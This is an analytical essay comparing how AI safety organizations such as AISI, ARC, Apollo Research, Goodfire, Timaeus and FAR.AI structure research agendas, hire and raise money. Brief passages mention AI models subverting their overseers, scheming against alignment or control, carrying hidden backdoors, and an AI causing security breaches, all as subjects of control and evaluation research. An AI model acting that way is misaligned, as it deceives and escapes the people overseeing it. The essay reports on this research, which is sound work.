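Ministers can change the direction of government institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggested a stronger emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks, but the name alone doesn't show that any team or budget changed.

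The institute continued to support alignment research after the change to "security" in its name. Five months later, it launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside research.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined AISI as a research director and later became its chief scientist, describes how it organized its research in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Soon after he arrived, AISI set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. AISI later split this team into several others.

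Irving attributes the split to differences between risks. AI companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can try to break those safeguards. When it began research on control, no company had defences against a model that might subvert its overseers, so the institute's researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring to guard against such models. Alignment is harder still, because people disagree more about what the danger is and how to test for it.

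By this account, the institute divided its teams according to the needs of the research. Over the same period, Irving went from spending roughly 80% of his advisory time on safety cases to spending about 80% on broader advice to most of the institute's research teams.

But Irving doesn't mention the renaming or give any budgets, so his account can't show how much ministers influenced the institute's priorities. He was also leaving on good terms and would remain an adviser, so he had little reason to criticize ministers. He does say that the institute's successes tend to earn it more freedom within government. Officials could therefore influence research without giving orders, if the institute's leaders favor projects whose results officials will value.

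Irving left for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit with "a portfolio of different bets within alignment" because he thought no single bet was very likely to work. So even a researcher who believes in diversification may pursue it by founding another organization.

### Why researchers are hard to move

In these cases, researchers changed methods within a team more readily than they moved between teams. Google DeepMind's group found new uses for its experience, and Apollo's remaining researchers kept working on scheming. But ARC's evaluators became a separate organization, and Apollo's interpretability researchers found other employers. None of the cases clearly shows a director moving people from a failed agenda to an unrelated one, though FAR.AI may have done so when it dropped value alignment.

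Internal transfers could still be fairly common. An organization usually doesn't need to announce that a researcher has changed teams, whereas a new organization or a co-founder's departure attracts attention. The evidence therefore probably makes spin-outs look more common relative to internal transfers than they are.

Researchers can be hard to move between agendas because they lack the skills for the new work or don't want to do it. An ARC theorist may spend years learning mathematics that an evaluation team would rarely use. Sharkey's team already worked with neural networks at an organization that evaluated them, and could probably have learned to build behavioural tests. But its members could continue their own research at Goodfire, so Apollo could have kept them only by offering something better than a job on someone else's agenda.

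A poor match can make an internal transfer worse than closing. In the invented example, suppose the organization's only other agenda suits the ten researchers so badly that they are 30% as productive as before. Transferring them immediately would yield 9 effective researcher-years. If they instead took nine months to find work at which they were 70% as productive, they would achieve 15.75.

An organization could make it easier to move people by choosing agendas that need similar skills, but such agendas are also more likely to share assumptions. Much of the Google DeepMind team's old and new work uses the internal activity of models. If very capable models learned to disguise that activity, several of its projects could fail together. ARC's theory and METR's evaluations depended on much more independent assumptions, but few people could have moved between them.

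Engineers may be easier to move than the researchers who lead agendas. FAR.AI began by lending engineers to other people's agendas. An engineer who can train models and run large experiments could use the same skills on several agendas based on quite different bets. A multi-agenda organization could therefore keep a shared group of engineers and move them as results come in, while accepting that some research leaders will leave when their agenda ends.

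## How the choice affects hiring and funding

An organization that moves engineers between agendas has to recruit them without promising a particular project. A single-agenda organization should find recruiting easier because it can tell applicants what all of its work is for, and its job notices should give them a clearer idea of what they would be doing.

### What applicants learn from a job notice

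The Alignment Research Center's 2023 notice *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* links to sample problems and recommends them as the best way for applicants to find out whether they could contribute. Some of the problems were self-contained mathematics. Another was to fix the flaws in cumulant propagation, the algorithm that ARC later used to beat sampling on random networks. Applicants could therefore try part of ARC's agenda before applying.

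A single agenda can still be hard to explain, as Matolcsi found at ARC. ARC also adopted a new goal in 2025, so anyone who joined because of the 2023 notice was soon working towards a different one.

In early 2025, Timaeus advertised for a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer. The work it listed was all based on singular learning theory. Staff would extend the theory's measurements to larger models, apply them to practical problems such as detecting hidden backdoors, and develop the theory itself.

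Goodfire is clear about its purpose but less specific about daily work. According to its 2026 job posting, *Research Scientist*, a new scientist might study how models represent information, try high-risk "moonshots" or turn research into tools for customers. Goodfire decides during interviews which group each person will join.

In December 2023, by contrast, FAR.AI wrote in *What's New at FAR.AI* that it was particularly eager to hire senior engineers or "research scientists with a vision for a novel agenda". It couldn't tell these scientists what they would work on, because they were supposed to bring the idea. Other applicants could learn more from its *Research Scientist* notice, which names interpretability methods that FAR.AI has developed. But FAR.AI also wants people in this role who can explore new directions where progress may be hard to recognize.

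| Organization | Date of notice | Work offered | What applicants need | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2023 | Problems from one theoretical approach | Strong theoretical background, but no alignment experience | $150,000–400,000 |
| Timaeus | Early 2025 | Three areas, all using one theory | Mathematics or engineering, machine learning, and some familiarity with the agenda | $70,000–140,000 |
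| Goodfire | 2026 | Interpretability, with the group chosen later | PhD or equivalent experience, and deep familiarity with large models | $200,000–400,000, plus equity |
| FAR.AI | Undated | Existing agendas or the applicant's own | Open to experienced and first-time research scientists | $80,000–175,000 |

FAR.AI's pay figure comes from a job-board copy of another *Research Scientist* notice. The notices differ in date and seniority, but the table gives little reason to think pay depends on the number of agendas, because single-agenda organizations offer both the highest and lowest salaries.

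The notices partly support the claim about clarity. ARC and Timaeus could show applicants the problems they would work on, while FAR.AI left the choice of problems more open. But a multi-agenda organization can be just as specific when it hires for an existing project. Some applicants may also prefer variety, and FAR.AI presents its portfolio as an attraction in *Head of Engineering (Research)*.

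### How many people could apply

If ARC and Timaeus hired only people who already knew their theories, they would have almost nobody to choose from. Few people work on either theory, and many of them are already at the two organizations.

Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center both recruit from larger fields and teach the theory afterwards. Timaeus didn't require in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. The Alignment Research Center still doesn't require experience with machine learning experiments, but considers it a plus. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists can all apply, so the pool is potentially much larger than the field of AI safety.

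Teaching people the theory takes time. Most of ARC's team first came as visiting researchers, usually for about 10 weeks, so that both sides could judge the fit. In 2023 ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to stay. If that proportion still holds, gaining five permanent researchers means hosting ten visitors, for about 100 weeks in total. Visitors do useful research during that time, but ARC's few experienced researchers have to supervise them.

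Goodfire can draw on a larger group of specialists, since many more people work on reverse-engineering networks. It prefers but doesn't require experience with interpretability, alignment or safe model development. Goodfire asked for at least two years of relevant experience in an older version of its *Research Scientist* job listing, but in the newer one it invites people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. However, staff usually have to work in San Francisco five days a week, which may exclude more people than the agenda does.

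FAR.AI's search for people to lead new agendas may have had the smallest pool of candidates. Many people can carry out a research plan, but fewer can devise and lead one, and some of those would rather start their own organization. In a 2026 *Research Scientist* job notice, FAR.AI tried to attract such people by offering to "incubate" an experienced scientist's agenda. It could also hire junior scientists to work on existing projects, so it didn't depend on finding many people with their own ideas.

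Apollo Research's experience suggests that having several agendas does not necessarily deter good candidates. In December 2024, when it still worked on evaluations, interpretability and governance, Apollo reported that it had hired five full-time staff in six months, that all five were its first choices, and that its applicants were becoming more senior. But this is a small sample from an update that also asked for donations, and Apollo gave no comparable figures for a period when it had only one agenda.

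### Colleagues who agree

A clear agenda also discourages people who doubt it from applying. Goodfire wrote in its February 2026 funding announcement that its staff "share a conviction" that interpretability is the most important technical problem of their generation and that they might be able to solve it. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind but believed his life's work meant "going all in on Goodfire".

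Shared conviction can help people through years of difficult work, but it is weak evidence that the work will succeed. Suppose 100 qualified researchers consider a bet. Eighty give it a 5% chance of success and 20 give it a 30% chance, an average of 10%. If only those 20 apply to a new organization pursuing it, everyone there will think the chance is 30%. Their agreement adds no information, because it results from who applied.

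The problem can get worse over time if people who lose confidence leave, as Matolcsi did. A multi-agenda organization also attracts people who believe in their own projects, but their colleagues may prefer another project and can argue for moving resources to it.

Goodfire's staff disagree about methods, as Cammarata's essay showed. Such disagreement can stop a company from keeping a bad method for too long, but it is less likely to make the company question interpretability itself, since people who doubt that interpretability can work have little reason to join.

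### Where specialists can go

A specialist may have few other potential employers. Someone who has spent five years on heuristic explanations could struggle to find another safety organization that wants the same research, which could make it harder to admit that the agenda has failed. Apollo's interpretability researchers were fortunate that Goodfire wanted to continue their work.

But many of the skills are less specialized than the theories. Timaeus wanted its new engineer to run experiments on models with up to about 100 billion parameters, which would be useful experience at many AI companies. ARC's theorists can publish for a wider audience. ARC's *Researcher*, a later notice, points applicants to ARC papers from mainstream conferences on machine learning and theoretical computer science. Other employers can use publications like these to judge a researcher who leaves.

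An organization can reduce the risk further by encouraging staff to publish general methods and work with outsiders. This leaves them somewhat less time for the agenda, but makes them freer to say if the agenda is failing.

### Growth at narrow and broad organizations

Timaeus shows that an organization doing theoretical research on a single agenda can attract donors. It began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, enough to pay two of them for a year at the lowest salary it later advertised. By early 2025, it had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. It expected to grow to as many as 12 people, and in 2026 it had about 20.

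A budget of this size can depend heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy's grant to Timaeus, for example, would cover more than 60% of it.

Timaeus also applied its theory to a wider range of problems as it grew. One of its stated reasons for working on immediate safety problems was to build the credibility it would need to influence more advanced systems. Donors may find such projects easier to judge than a mathematical theory, so a single-agenda organization can take on more varied work without abandoning its agenda.

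FAR.AI received much more money than Timaeus. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the commitments secured in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money also pays for events, fellowships and a governance division, and some of it may cover several years, so it isn't directly comparable with Timaeus's annual budget.

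FAR.AI says that having several funders makes it more resilient and independent. Suppose five funders each provide a fifth of a budget, and each has an independent 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance that all five withdraw that year is about 0.03%, compared with 20% for a single funder providing the whole budget. But there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five withdraws, so the organization would often lose part of its budget. If the funders follow one another's judgement, the chance of losing all of them is much higher.

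Having several funders can also make rebalancing harder, because a donor who supports one agenda may not let the director spend the money on another. FAR.AI did not say how much of its $30 million it could move freely between agendas, or how much each funder gave.

Single-agenda organizations can also have several funders, but a multi-agenda organization may have more to offer them. For instance, a donor who cares about governance could support FAR.AI's new division without having a view on the organization's technical research.

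FAR.AI's history suggests that running several agendas doesn't guarantee funding. In December 2023 it already had a diverse portfolio and wanted to hire up to five more technical staff, but its secured funding would comfortably cover only one or two. Two years later it planned to double its research staff. It was still running several agendas, so something else must explain most of the change. FAR.AI had a longer record by then, and funders may have become more interested in AI safety.

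Comparisons between organizations are even less conclusive. Timaeus and FAR.AI rely mainly on donors, while Goodfire sells shares. Some founders were already well known, and each organization looked for money at a different time. It is therefore unclear how much of any difference in funding comes from the number of agendas and how much comes from legal form, founders' reputation or timing.

### Apollo becomes a company

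Apollo had many supporters in 2024, but its leaders said fundraising still took meaningful time away from their technical work and management. Apollo tried to always keep at least six months of spending in reserve. Its leaders wanted long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year, partly to hire more people and pay more competitive salaries.

Thirteen months later, on January 20, 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It cited growing demand and didn't mention its earlier trouble with donors, though a company that can sell shares depends less on donations. Apollo had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might convert, so the idea predated the shortfall in donations.

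The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, and investors offered more money than Apollo needed. The round was for its products, while philanthropy would continue to pay for governance work and some research. Apollo bought intellectual property from its non-profit at a price assessed by an outside firm.

Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first. It plans to reserve a second seat when the board grows to six. The other directors could still outvote these two unless Apollo adds further safeguards, which it says it is working on.

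The conversion gave Apollo a new source of money, but it also gave some people a financial interest in which agendas succeed. Investors who funded a monitoring product will probably want Apollo to assign good engineers to it. If researchers later found evidence that such monitors don't work on more capable models, Apollo would have to choose between acting on that evidence and protecting its main product.

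### Investors in a single bet

Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from investors including the AI company Anthropic, according to its *Announcing our $50M Series A*. On February 5, 2026, it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) also reported. The venture firm B Capital led that round, and another of its investors, Juniper Ventures, had also invested in Apollo.

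OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire became public in November. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

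Focus alone does not explain this price. The security breaches made interpretability more urgent for OpenAI, and Altman's particular interest in Cammarata's work, which The Information reported, may also have mattered. A broader organization that employed Cammarata might have attracted the same attention.

The talks did not lead to a purchase. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and the research group Transluce as the four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

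In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also wrote that Goodfire had reportedly refused the acquisition because it believed it could be more valuable on its own.

Apollo acts more like an outside inspector. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access.

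OpenAI gave each group work that suited its expertise, which suggests that being known for one subject can help an organization find partners. But Apollo specializes in a problem, scheming, and studies it in several ways. An organization can therefore be easy for clients to understand without depending on one technical approach.

If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, interpretability would have become one agenda among many at a much larger company, and OpenAI could have moved the researchers to other work if it lost interest in the field. As a separate company, Goodfire can work with several AI developers and has more control over its research, but it has no other agenda to fall back on.

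Investors can make such a bet safer by paying for more attempts. Suppose Goodfire has 100 employees who each cost $600,000 a year, including computing power. The $150 million would last two and a half years, long enough to try another two or three methods if each took about a year. Apollo's usual nine months of funding would not have covered one. But investors often expect a company to grow quickly, and if Goodfire doubled its staff, its money would last only 15 months.

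Investors can also make a disappointing research agenda harder to abandon. Suppose the company has $60 million left, and one more year of research has a 10% chance of making it worth $1 billion. Continuing has an expected value of $100 million, so investors would prefer it to taking back their $60 million, even though the research will probably fail. This calculation leaves out what 100 researchers could have done for AI safety elsewhere. Employees who own shares have a similar reason to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein's findings on small drug companies with large cash reserves offer some support for this concern.

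But investors don't necessarily care whether Goodfire sticks to interpretability, and they could support a pivot to anything more profitable, even if it does little for safety. According to Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training*, the company now develops and deploys its own models. It could use them to test whether interpretability improves training, but they could also keep the company in business even if it never shows that people can understand neural networks well enough to make them safe.

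Donors could fund a single research agenda for several years without expecting a profit, and agree at the start on the results that would justify renewal, as Rodriques and Marblestone proposed for focused research organizations. Researchers would have time to develop a difficult idea, and neither they nor the donors would hold shares that lost value if it failed. Such commitments can be hard to get, though. Apollo was still looking for long-term donors 18 months after its launch, even though its tests of OpenAI's models had already attracted wide attention.
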